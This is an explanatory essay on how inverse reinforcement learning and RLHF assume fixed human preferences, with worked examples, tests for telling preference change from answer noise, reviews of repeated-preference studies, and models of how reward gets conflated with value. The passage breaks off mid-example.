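# Fixed and changing human preferences in preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning

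## How machines learn preferences, and what they assume stays fixed

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses what people do, choose or say to estimate what they want. Recommender systems use it to pick the next video or article, and chatbot companies use it to train models on people's judgements of rival answers. In one branch, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), researchers start with a record of someone's actions and look for a goal that would explain them.

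Nearly all of these methods assume that a single reward function, unchanged over time, explains all of a person's choices. This is called the fixed-preference assumption, or stationarity. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find it throughout current techniques for making AI systems act on people's preferences. They call it unrealistic because people change, and the AI systems that serve them may cause some of the change. The assumption is easy to miss because researchers mostly make it implicitly, by using standard formulas that don't include time.

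### The decision model

Most of this work describes a person as acting in a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives a compact definition of an MDP as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that determines which state follows from an action, a reward function $R$ that gives each state a number, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

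Take a woman who goes running every morning. The state might include the weather, her fitness and how well she slept. Her actions are to run or to stay in. The transition function describes what running does to her fitness, and the reward function scores how good each state is in itself for her. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Once she has a policy, every state also has a value, which is the total discounted reward she can expect from there onward:

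$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E\big[R(s_1) + \gamma R(s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_3) + \cdots\big]$$

Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on are the states that follow $s_0$ when she acts on $\pi$. A wet road at six in the morning can have a low reward and a high value.

Reward and value correspond roughly to ends and means. A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something she wants because she believes it leads to something else. If the woman runs only to stay healthy, health is the terminal goal and has reward, while running is instrumental and has only value. If she loves running, the run itself also has reward. Her behavior looks the same in both cases. Steinhardt and Evans give an extreme example in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly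 99% of the time. Treating means as ends is called conflation, the subject of "Separating ends from means in what people choose".

### From behaviour to a reward function

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took up the reverse problem of extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Copying the behaviour itself is of little use once circumstances change. If a runner's usual park closes, a copied policy still sends the runner to the locked gate, while a reward function that favours health can point to another route.

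To get from actions back to rewards one needs an account of how people act on their rewards, and nobody acts perfectly. The usual choice is a Boltzmann model. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ stand for the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The probability of an action is then

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

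where $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise. Near zero, the person always takes the best action; when it is very large she picks at random. Suppose a run costs the woman 1 unit of effort and brings later health worth 3, so that running scores 2 and staying in scores 0. With $\lambda = 1$ she runs with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 88%. The model therefore predicts a missed morning about once in eight days, with nothing to explain.

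For a whole record of behaviour $j$, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the single actions and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(j \mid R) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R), \qquad P(R \mid j) \propto P(j \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Ho and colleagues state that this step requires the person's policy to be stationary and Markovian. The index $t$ appears on the states and actions but not on $R$.

Because the likelihood is a product, it does not depend on the order of the choices. Suppose the woman runs on the first thirty of sixty mornings and stays in on the last thirty, and the mornings are alike in everything the model records. The formula gives this record the same probability as one in which she alternates. The best single reward function gives each action a probability of one half, which means either that she is indifferent to running or (since $\lambda$ is usually unknown too) that she cares but acts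 almost at random. Neither was true on any of the sixty days. Under that fit, the record has a probability of about $10^{-18}$. With two reward functions, one for each month and each giving her actual choice a probability of 88%, the figure is about $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The comparison somewhat favors the two-function account because the date of the switch is picked after the fact, but choosing among only sixty dates cannot account for a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude.

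A model's noise term will absorb almost any structure the model leaves out. Steinhardt and Evans showed this in a small simulation of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. They fitted a model in which she acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, the model assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than avoiding the effort. When she did finish, that probability returned to about where it had started, because heavy noise was now the model's best explanation of the whole sequence. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a common pattern in which people overweight the immediate present, never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Her goal stayed the same throughout, and the first model left out her procrastination. If her goal had changed and the model had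 left that out, the noise term would have absorbed the change too.

Other models of behaviour do not account for change over time either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most IRL algorithms assume behaviour is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal under maximum causal entropy, a variant that also favours policies that spread out their choices. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) say that all three amount to assuming noisy optimality, and that the observed behaviour is usually a stationary policy computed from one reward function.

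### From comparisons to a reward function

Chatbot developers seldom watch people act. They show a person a prompt $x$ and two answers, and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such answers into rewards. The probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $a'$ is

$$p(a \succ a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is Boltzmann choice between two options with the noise set to 1. Options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and an option whose reward is higher by about 2.2 is chosen 90% of the time.

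In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit $r$ to a large set of comparisons and then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$E\big[\,r(x,a) - \tau\, D_{KL}[\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot|x)]\,\big]$$

The second term is a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, with $\tau$ setting its strength. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The best policy for this objective satisfies $r(x,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{ref}(a|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, so developers can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train on the comparisons directly:

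$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_{(x,a,a')} -\log \sigma\Big(\tau \log \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{ref}(a|x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a'|x)}{\pi_{ref}(a'|x)}\Big)$$

Each data point consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, with no record of when the person chose. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that all of these methods assume preferences are stationary, so changes in preference over time "appear as label noise".

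Old data can also outweigh new data. Suppose 700 comparisons date from a period when nine people in ten preferred a formal answer to a casual one, and 300 from a later period when nine in ten preferred the casual one. The pooled share for the formal answer is 66%, so the fitted reward difference is about +0.66, whereas the later comparisons alone would give −2.2. A chatbot trained on the pooled data would lean towards formal answers even though most people now prefer casual ones, and more training on the same data would not correct this. The shift can occur without any individual changing their mind, because different people may be answering the questions. Son and colleagues list this among the causes of preference drift, along with new information and social influence.

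### The runner stops

Three things may stay fixed in these models, and they are easy to confuse. A fixed reward function means that what the person wants stays constant. A fixed policy means that she would choose the same action, or choose with the same probabilities, whenever she was in the same state. A fixed environment means that actions keep having the same effects. For example, the main method in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds the transition probabilities constant while it infers the reward, and only an appendix relaxes this assumption.

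A person's reward function can change while their policy stays the same. This happens when a woman who took up running for her health comes to do it for pleasure. The policy can also change while the goal stays the same. Ho and colleagues asked two groups of people to walk across a grid to the same goal square, one group just to get there and the other to show a partner where it was. On the trials where a different route showed the goal more clearly, the second group took that route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

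Now suppose the runner stops running. The alarm rings, and she stays in. She has a software assistant that sets the alarm, suggests routes and monitors her training. At least four explanations fit what it can observe.

Her goal may have changed, so that she now cares less about fitness and would rather paint in the early light. In the model, $R$ has changed. The assistant should cancel the alarm, drop the routes and help with the painting if she wants help. It should not try to persuade her to return to her old goal. Even this case can be difficult. In a parallel example from Carroll and colleagues, a user asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. They analyse such cases using a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the reward function itself can change, and "Choosing which of a person's successive preferences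 to serve" returns to it.

Or her belief about running may have changed. She has read that it ruins the knees, and she stopped because she wants to be healthy. $R$ and the world are the same, but her beliefs about $T$ have changed. The assistant should therefore check the claim. If it is wrong for someone like her, the assistant should tell her so, show her the evidence and leave the decision to her. If it is right, she may want to hear about swimming. The worst response would be to record that she has stopped caring about exercise. IRL readily makes this kind of mistake when it assumes people have full knowledge. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the algorithm concludes that the person wanted a walk.

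Her circumstances may have changed instead, perhaps because she sprained an ankle or started a job with an early shift. If the model's state includes injuries and work hours, the reward, policy and environment can all be unchanged, because her policy already included "rest when injured". If the state leaves them out, the same facts look like a change in her. The assistant should help her work around the obstacle, perhaps by suggesting an evening route, and keep the plan for when her ankle heals.

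The last possibility is that she slept badly and the day was an exception. The noise term accounts for such exceptions, and the right response is to set the alarm for tomorrow as usual. This is probably the best explanation on the first morning, but it becomes a poor one if the behavior continues for two weeks.

A learner with a fixed reward function and a fixed transition function can explain all this only through the reward or the noise. Skalse and Abate proved that small errors elsewhere in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model is robust to at least moderate errors about how people choose, but none of the three standard models is robust to a wrong transition function or discount factor. If the runner now acts on a different belief about her knees and the learner keeps the old $T$, it can infer a wrong reward function however much data it has.

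Whether a preference counts as changed also depends on what the state includes. Carroll and colleagues mention a person who does not want breakfast because she has just eaten it. Her reward function is constant if the state includes hunger, but otherwise it appears to change every morning. They think it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, but they note that current methods do not separate the two, so a learned reward function reflects beliefs and moods as well as wants.

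### Why one fixed reward function

IRL needs some assumption about how a person's reward functions on different days are related. If the runner could have a new reward function every day, the learner would have only one morning's evidence about each. Evidence is already limited in IRL, because many different reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The simplest assumption is that the reward function stays the same.

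Economics also offers a serious argument for treating preferences as fixed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, as stable over time and the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, the economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood, rather than conclude that tastes changed. They called the assumption of unstable tastes a "convenient crutch" for an analysis that has bogged down.

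In Stigler and Becker's model, a household combines market goods with time and skill to produce what it really wants, which they call commodities. Only the commodities enter its utility function, so demand for a good can change widely while the underlying wants stay fixed. Their best-known example is music. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, and Stigler and Becker explain this by the skill that listening builds, which makes each further hour yield more appreciation, rather than by the more obvious explanation that their taste has grown. They similarly treat advertising as changing what consumers know, or think they know, about a product. Faced with the runner, they would ask what had made fitness harder for her to achieve, or what she had heard about knees, well before they accepted that she cared less about fitness.

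This seems right as a warning against lazy explanation, and three of the four accounts of the runner support it, but it is weaker as a claim about people. Stigler and Becker themselves say that it can't be proved directly and should be judged by its results. An apparent change in taste can nearly always be explained by a change in something else, even something nobody can observe. They reply that prices and incomes obey known laws, such as demand falling when price rises, while tastes can explain anything. *Preference Discovery* notes that psychological models, by contrast, generally don't assume stable, context-independent preferences, and it cites experiments in which people failed to predict changes in their own tastes. People do seem fairly good at predicting what they will enjoy when the experience is familiar and immediate.

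Economists and assistants also have different aims. An economist who attributes what happens in a market to prices when the real cause was taste has a worse theory, though it may still predict well. An assistant that makes the equivalent mistake about the runner gives her the wrong help. Carroll and colleagues add that a system in regular contact with people can change what they want, which makes the effect too important to leave out.

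In many settings, it is harmless to assume that preferences stay fixed. A driver's values will not change during an hour of demonstrating how to park. At the other extreme, Carroll and colleagues describe learning from the same person twice, 80 years apart. Most applications lie somewhere between. Even when preferences do change, the assumption does no damage if the old and new reward functions rank the available actions in the same order. For example, people's taste in tone may drift for years while they still prefer correct arithmetic. Frequent refitting on fresh data also helps, as long as the system itself is not changing the preferences. The runner's assistant has none of these protections. Its data go back months, the right action depends on which explanation is true, and the alarm it sets can change what the runner prefers.

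## Checking whether a preference has changed or the answers are noisy

On Monday the runner tells her assistant that she would rather run than paint tomorrow, and on Friday she says the opposite. She may have changed her mind, or she may have no firm view and could have given both answers within five minutes. A designer can separate these possibilities, at least on average, by asking people the same question twice in one session and again some days later. If their answers are only noisy, two answers given minutes apart should disagree about as often as two given days apart. More disagreement between sessions than within them is evidence of change.

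### The calculation

Suppose a group of people answer a set of two-option questions, each of them twice, and 12% of the repeated answers disagree. Some days later they answer again, and 20% of the answers disagree across the two sessions. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the preference itself reversed. Where it did not reverse, answers still disagree 12% of the time. Where it did, they disagree 88% of the time, because noise occasionally cancels the reversal. So

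$$0.12(1-q) + 0.88q = 0.20, \qquad q = \frac{0.08}{0.76} \approx 0.105$$

Preferences really changed in about 10.5% of cases. This is more than the 8-point difference between the two disagreement rates because noise hides some reversals. In general, the share of preferences that changed is $q = (b-w)/(1-2w)$, where $w$ is the disagreement rate within a session and $b$ is the rate between sessions.

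The result describes the group and is much less informative about any one person. Of the 20 disagreements in every 100 cases, about 11 come from noise and 9 from change, so a single reversal is slightly more likely to be noise. Asking the question twice in each session makes it much easier to tell the two apart. If someone gives one answer twice on the first day and the other answer twice on the second, the probability of a real change is about 93% with these numbers.

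The test also needs a fair amount of data. With 100 repeated pairs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. With 400 of each, the standard error is about 2.6 points.

Psychologists use a similar argument in true and error models. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* explains that in these models, a choice either matches the person's true preference or is a mistake. The models assume that mistakes are independent and that preferences do not change over short periods.

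Both assumptions can fail. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they disagree with themselves too rarely within a session, and the formula overstates the change. Shuffling the layout makes this less likely. Preferences may also change within a session, in which case $w$ already includes some change and the formula understates the rest. In the snack-choice experiment in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people who saw the same pair of snacks twice were less likely to repeat their choice the further apart the two trials were. It is safer to record the time between every two answers and check whether disagreement rises with it.

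Choosing which questions to repeat based on the first answers can make fixed preferences appear to change. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* shows this by simulating participants who rate some items, choose between items they rated equally, and then rate everything again. Their true preferences don't change, but their ratings of the chosen items rise relative to the rejected ones. This happens because two items with equal first ratings are seldom equally liked. People tend to choose the one they like more, and the second ratings tend to reflect that difference. An assistant that rechecked only surprising answers would likewise mistake noise for changes in preference.

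### Who should get the kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected the most extensive data of this kind in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should have priority for the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependants, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Consecutive sessions were about two days apart on average.

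People departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

These percentages can't go straight into the formula. Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of a person's answers to a question that match their most common answer to it. Someone who departs from that answer 20% of the time will disagree with themselves in roughly a third of repeated pairs. The measure also makes people who answer at random look more consistent than they are. Over six presentations, a person tossing a coin would match their most common answer about 66% of the time on average. An instability of 20% is therefore more than half the roughly 34% expected from pure guessing.

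The design allows the two-rate test, but Keswani and colleagues pool the repeats from within and between sessions into one measure, so the 6–20% range mixes noise with change in unknown proportions. They argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it was higher on comparisons that a person found difficult, among people who weighed more features, and (modestly) when people took longer to decide. These patterns show that the instability has causes, but they aren't evidence against a fixed reward function, since the Boltzmann model also predicts that people will answer inconsistently when options have nearly equal reward.

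An earlier, smaller study supports this reading. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people, stability was above 99% on average for easy comparisons and 86–88% for controversial ones. They point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time without changing how they decide.

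A measure that Keswani and colleagues call model stability gives better evidence of change. For each person and each session, they fitted a logistic model, which gives every feature a weight and predicts which patient the person will choose. They then measured how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient, correcting for chance agreement. Constant noise alone would produce the same agreement whether the sessions were two days apart or eight. Agreement fell as the gap grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

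Models fitted to only 60 answers will also differ for statistical reasons. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible comparisons. For a simulated chooser who followed one rule without mistakes, the models matched on about 88%, so more than half of the disagreement could come from the fitting. Boerstler and colleagues treat the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided, but a person with fixed priorities who made occasional mistakes would also fall below 88%. A fairer benchmark would give the simulated chooser the error rate that people show within a session.

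### Different kinds of instability

Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how much their preference models shifted. The 147 people with steady answers and steady models relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them, as did the 49 with steady answers but shifting models. Another 55 gave unsteady answers although their models changed little, and they weighed many features in every session.

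The largest group, 153 people, was unsteady on both measures, with feature weights that moved a great deal from one session to the next. They answered faster than the group of 55, which fits careless answering at least as well as it fits people rethinking their values. The measure of movement also adds up squared changes across sessions, so it grows whether the weights shift steadily or jump back and forth.

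Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the personal networks for every group.

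They also trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For the unsteady group, errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four cases, which again suggests some real drift. But in their regression for networks trained on the first session, the unsteady group started about 10 points worse than the steady group and lost at most about 3 more over the next 240 questions. For these people, noise seems to have been a bigger obstacle than change, at least over a week or two.

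Even a clear trend can be hard to interpret. People who came to use fewer features may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired of making decisions about kidneys. Keswani and colleagues note that a system should follow the change in the first case and perhaps ignore it in the second. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, because choices alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

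### Principles that lasted two years

People's preferences look much more stable when they are asked about general principles. In 2023 the PRISM project asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to write a few sentences on how an AI system should behave, and to rate chatbots' answers. About 22 months later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, showed 530 of these people their old statements and asked each person whether the statement still represented their preferences. Of the 530, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed. Over the same period, the share of the group who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%.

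This is the best evidence here for the fixed-preference assumption, and it covers a much longer period than the kidney studies. But the figure is probably too high. Recognising one's own words is easier than producing them again, and people like to appear consistent. People who say a statement no longer fits may also expect to be asked what should replace it, and participants had already had a long series of conversations with chatbots. Many of the statements must have been easy to agree with, since they were requests for things like honesty and a lack of bias. A useful comparison would be how many people would have endorsed a stranger's statement.

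The edits people made next also complicate the figure. Kirk and colleagues invited everyone to edit the old text until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 people changed something. Only 42 people had not agreed that the text still represented them, so at least 206 had endorsed it before changing it. Many of the edits were small and some only corrected the wording, but others relaxed or replaced a rule.

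Kirk and colleagues also sorted the topics in the statements into 20 clusters. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of people. This comparison has the same weakness as the 92% figure, because people wrote their 2025 statements by editing their 2023 ones, and anything they left alone counted as unchanged.

The 530 people who returned resembled the original 1,500 in gender, education and region, though they were somewhat older. Their views may still have been more stable than those of the people who didn't return, because people who had lost interest in the subject or come to dislike AI may have been less willing to come back. If 75% of the other 970 would have endorsed their old statements, the figure for the whole original group would be 81%. A better design would ask a random half of the returning participants to write a new statement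 before seeing their old one, and would have judges compare the two statements without knowing when each was written.

PRISM-X also offers some evidence that does not depend on showing people their own words. Participants compared first replies from four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the model trained on their own 2023 ratings in 31.8% of trials, against 22.0% for the same model without this training. The old ratings evidently still helped, but a model trained on everyone's ratings together won 28.5% of the time, so most of the benefit came from tastes that people share, including a taste for longer answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether each person's preferences stayed the same.

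The kidney results and the 92% can both be right, because a person may want honest, balanced answers for years and still waver over which of two such answers is better. People in PRISM-X wavered in this way. When Kirk and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the four models with their rankings in the same trial, the favourite was the same in only 68.8% of cases.

### Answers without a preference behind them

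*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of them written with access to facts about the person. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first rated one answer much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

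Because the study didn't repeat questions within a session, the 68% agreement could reflect noisy answers, changed preferences, or both. If people would also have agreed with themselves 68% of the time after five minutes, nothing changed in three days. If they would have agreed 90% of the time, the formula puts real change at about 27%. That figure is approximate, because a person could call the answers equal the second time without having reversed their preference. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the strong preferences. That is reasonable if the aim is a clean benchmark, but it leaves out the close calls an assistant will often face.

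People can judge chatbot output consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, in reverse order. Annotators can judge similarity largely from the text itself, whereas they may have to form a preference when asked for one.

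Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take this possibility seriously. They draw on sixty years of survey research to sort the answers that annotators give into four types:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter and replies because the task requires it. They advise excluding such answers or giving them less weight.
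- A **constructed preference** is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It carries some information, but it may not survive a change of wording.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure of the task, such as confusing instructions or an answer that nobody read. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A **genuine preference** reflects the person's real values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled. It is suitable for training.

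To see how often each type occurs, they searched the original PRISM data for people who had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to artifacts and 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive.

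The categories are useful, but the counts depend heavily on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues coded the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is not surprising that they coded all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the 57% does not estimate how common non-attitudes are in general.

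A more serious gap here is that the taxonomy has no place for a genuine preference that has changed, and it counts stability over time as a mark of a genuine one. A designer who applied it strictly might discard the runner's answers just when she had taken up painting. Repeating questions within each session would prevent this. Someone with a non-attitude should contradict herself within minutes, while someone who has changed her mind should answer consistently within each session but differently between sessions.

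Discarding inconsistent annotators can also change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Part of this difference could arise because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

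### What the results allow a designer to do

| Disagreement within a session | Disagreement between sessions | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Equally low | Stable preferences | Pool answers from all dates and fit one reward function |
| Low | Clearly higher | Some preferences changed | Keep the dates, find out who changed and why, then refit |
| High | About the same | Noise, indifference or non-attitudes | Don't treat reversals as news; ask better questions or offer a choice |
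| High | Higher still | Noise and change together | Repeat questions within each session before deciding that any one person has changed |

The result in the first row justifies a fixed reward function only for the kind of question tested and for about as long as the test lasted. Five sessions over eight days provide little evidence about what someone will prefer next year. The PRISM-X result is a fair reason to keep using someone's two-year-old general instructions, with an occasional invitation to edit them, but it gives little reason to assume that the person would still make the same choice between two particular answers.

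Only the rows with extra disagreement between sessions give a reason to trust recent answers more than old ones, for example by down-weighting old labels ("Fitting a reward model that changes with time"). If the problem is noise, discarding the older half of the data makes the estimate about 40% less precise for no benefit. The test also does not identify the cause of a change, which may be the use of AI itself ("Measuring and limiting a system's own effect on preferences").

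When disagreement is high within a session, more data will help if people have weak preferences, because averaging many noisy answers shows which way they lean. If they have no preference, no amount of between-session data can reveal a change, because the denominator in the formula is zero at 50% disagreement. The designer can then try a different wording. If answers are steady under each wording but differ between wordings, the wording is producing the preference, and the designer should fix the question before training on the results. If answers remain random, the system can treat the options as equal when little is at stake. It should not do this when allocating kidneys because, as Boerstler and colleagues observe, the patients care who is chosen even if the person choosing is indifferent.

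The runner's assistant can do most of this by asking about her plans for the next day in two different ways on the same evening, then doing so again the following week. If she wavers both times, it should leave the alarm as it is and let her decide in the morning. If she is firm about running in the first week and firm about painting in the second, her goal, her beliefs about running or her circumstances have changed, and the assistant still has to find out which.

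## Separating ends from means in what people choose

Suppose the runner says she would rather run than paint, and says so again a week later, however the assistant words the question. The assistant now knows what she chooses but not why. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example of this problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice fits both explanations, but the usual learning methods tend to treat the vegetables as something she wants for their own sake.

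### Why a short clip carries long expectations

To learn a reward function for a robot or a game-playing program, researchers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The clips are short because nobody can compare whole futures, but people still judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it ends.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash. In the other, it scrapes the wall and gets away. If only the events inside the clips count, the first car does better, because it has no damage yet. Knox and colleagues expect most people to choose the second. Similarly, chess players who prefer a position in which they have just taken the opponent's queen may care only about winning, and value the capture because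 they think it will help them win.

A choice between clips therefore mixes reward with value. To recover the reward, a learner needs a model of how people combine the two.

### Three models of choice

The three main models have the same outer form. Each gives a clip $h$ a score, and the difference between two scores sets the probability of choosing one clip over the other:

$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\big(\text{score}(h) - \text{score}(h')\big)$$

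Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Let a clip of $n$ steps have states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ and actions $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$.

In the **partial return** model, which is the standard one, the score is the reward collected during the clip and nothing else:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

The **cumulative advantage** model scores the quality of the decisions. The advantage of an action is the expected total reward from taking it minus the expected total reward from acting as well as possible. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other:

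$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t,a_t), \qquad A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Knox and colleagues, who proposed this model, work with the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it regret.

The **bootstrapped return** model adds to the partial return the person's own estimate $V$ of what will follow the last state, whether or not that estimate is right:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_n)$$

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away.

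| Clip | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −4 | −9 |

Under partial return, people should be indifferent between these clips. Under either of the other models the gap is 4, so they should choose the clip that approaches the goal about 98% of the time. Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return agree here because both clips start in the same place, the outcomes don't depend on chance, and the person's estimates are right. The two models differ when chance affects the outcome. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the bootstrapped return includes the prize, while the cumulative advantage reflects only the poor decision to buy.

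Knox and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models on people recruited online. The participants first learned a delivery game, in which a van crosses a grid of roads and gains or loses money along the way. They then compared pairs of short clips. Removing those who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers scored each model by its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people chose. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual choice. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

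This is good evidence that expectations affect choices, though even the better model leaves most of the variation unexplained. It is weaker evidence about which model of expectations is right. Mistaken beliefs matter most when choosing between cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return, and the participants' beliefs were probably roughly correct because they had just learned how the game worked.

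### How a learner comes to store value as reward

Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when people choose by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return. The shortest clips give the clearest answer. Suppose a person in state $s$ compares a step to state $b$ with a step to state $c$. Both clips contain the reward of $s$, which cancels, so she chooses $b$ with probability $\sigma(V(b) - V(c))$. The value of $b$ here includes the reward of $b$ itself and everything she expects afterwards. The learner explains the same choice by the rewards of the states in the clip, so its formula is $\sigma(\hat r(b) - \hat r(c))$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward function. With unlimited data, the learner matches how often she chooses each option, and therefore

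$$\hat r(b) - \hat r(c) = V(b) - V(c)$$

The paper's main theorem about standard reward learning is that if a chain of such comparisons connects every pair of states, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. More data cannot correct this mistake, and checking the learner's predictions on further comparisons of this kind would not reveal it, because those predictions are all correct. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

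Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation, $\beta$, to describe such mixtures. A learned reward function conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, for some constants $c > 0$ and $k$,

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V^*(s)$$

where $\beta$ is above 0 and at most 1. At $\beta = 1$ the learner has stored pure value, as in the theorem. The constants are there because stretching or shifting a reward function does not change which policy earns the highest average reward per step, which is the standard of success in this paper. $V^*$ is the value function of the best policy, with every reward measured relative to the average reward which that policy earns.

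### Three states and a prize

Marklund and colleagues use a task with three states to show that even a little conflation can do a lot of harm. The states can be pictured as resting, training and racing, for someone who loves race day, dislikes the hard training just before it and needs a long rest afterwards. Resting has a reward of 0, training has −1, and the race has a large reward $M$. She can try to move on or stay where she is. An attempt to leave the resting state succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. From training she can go straight to the race, and the race leads straight back to rest.

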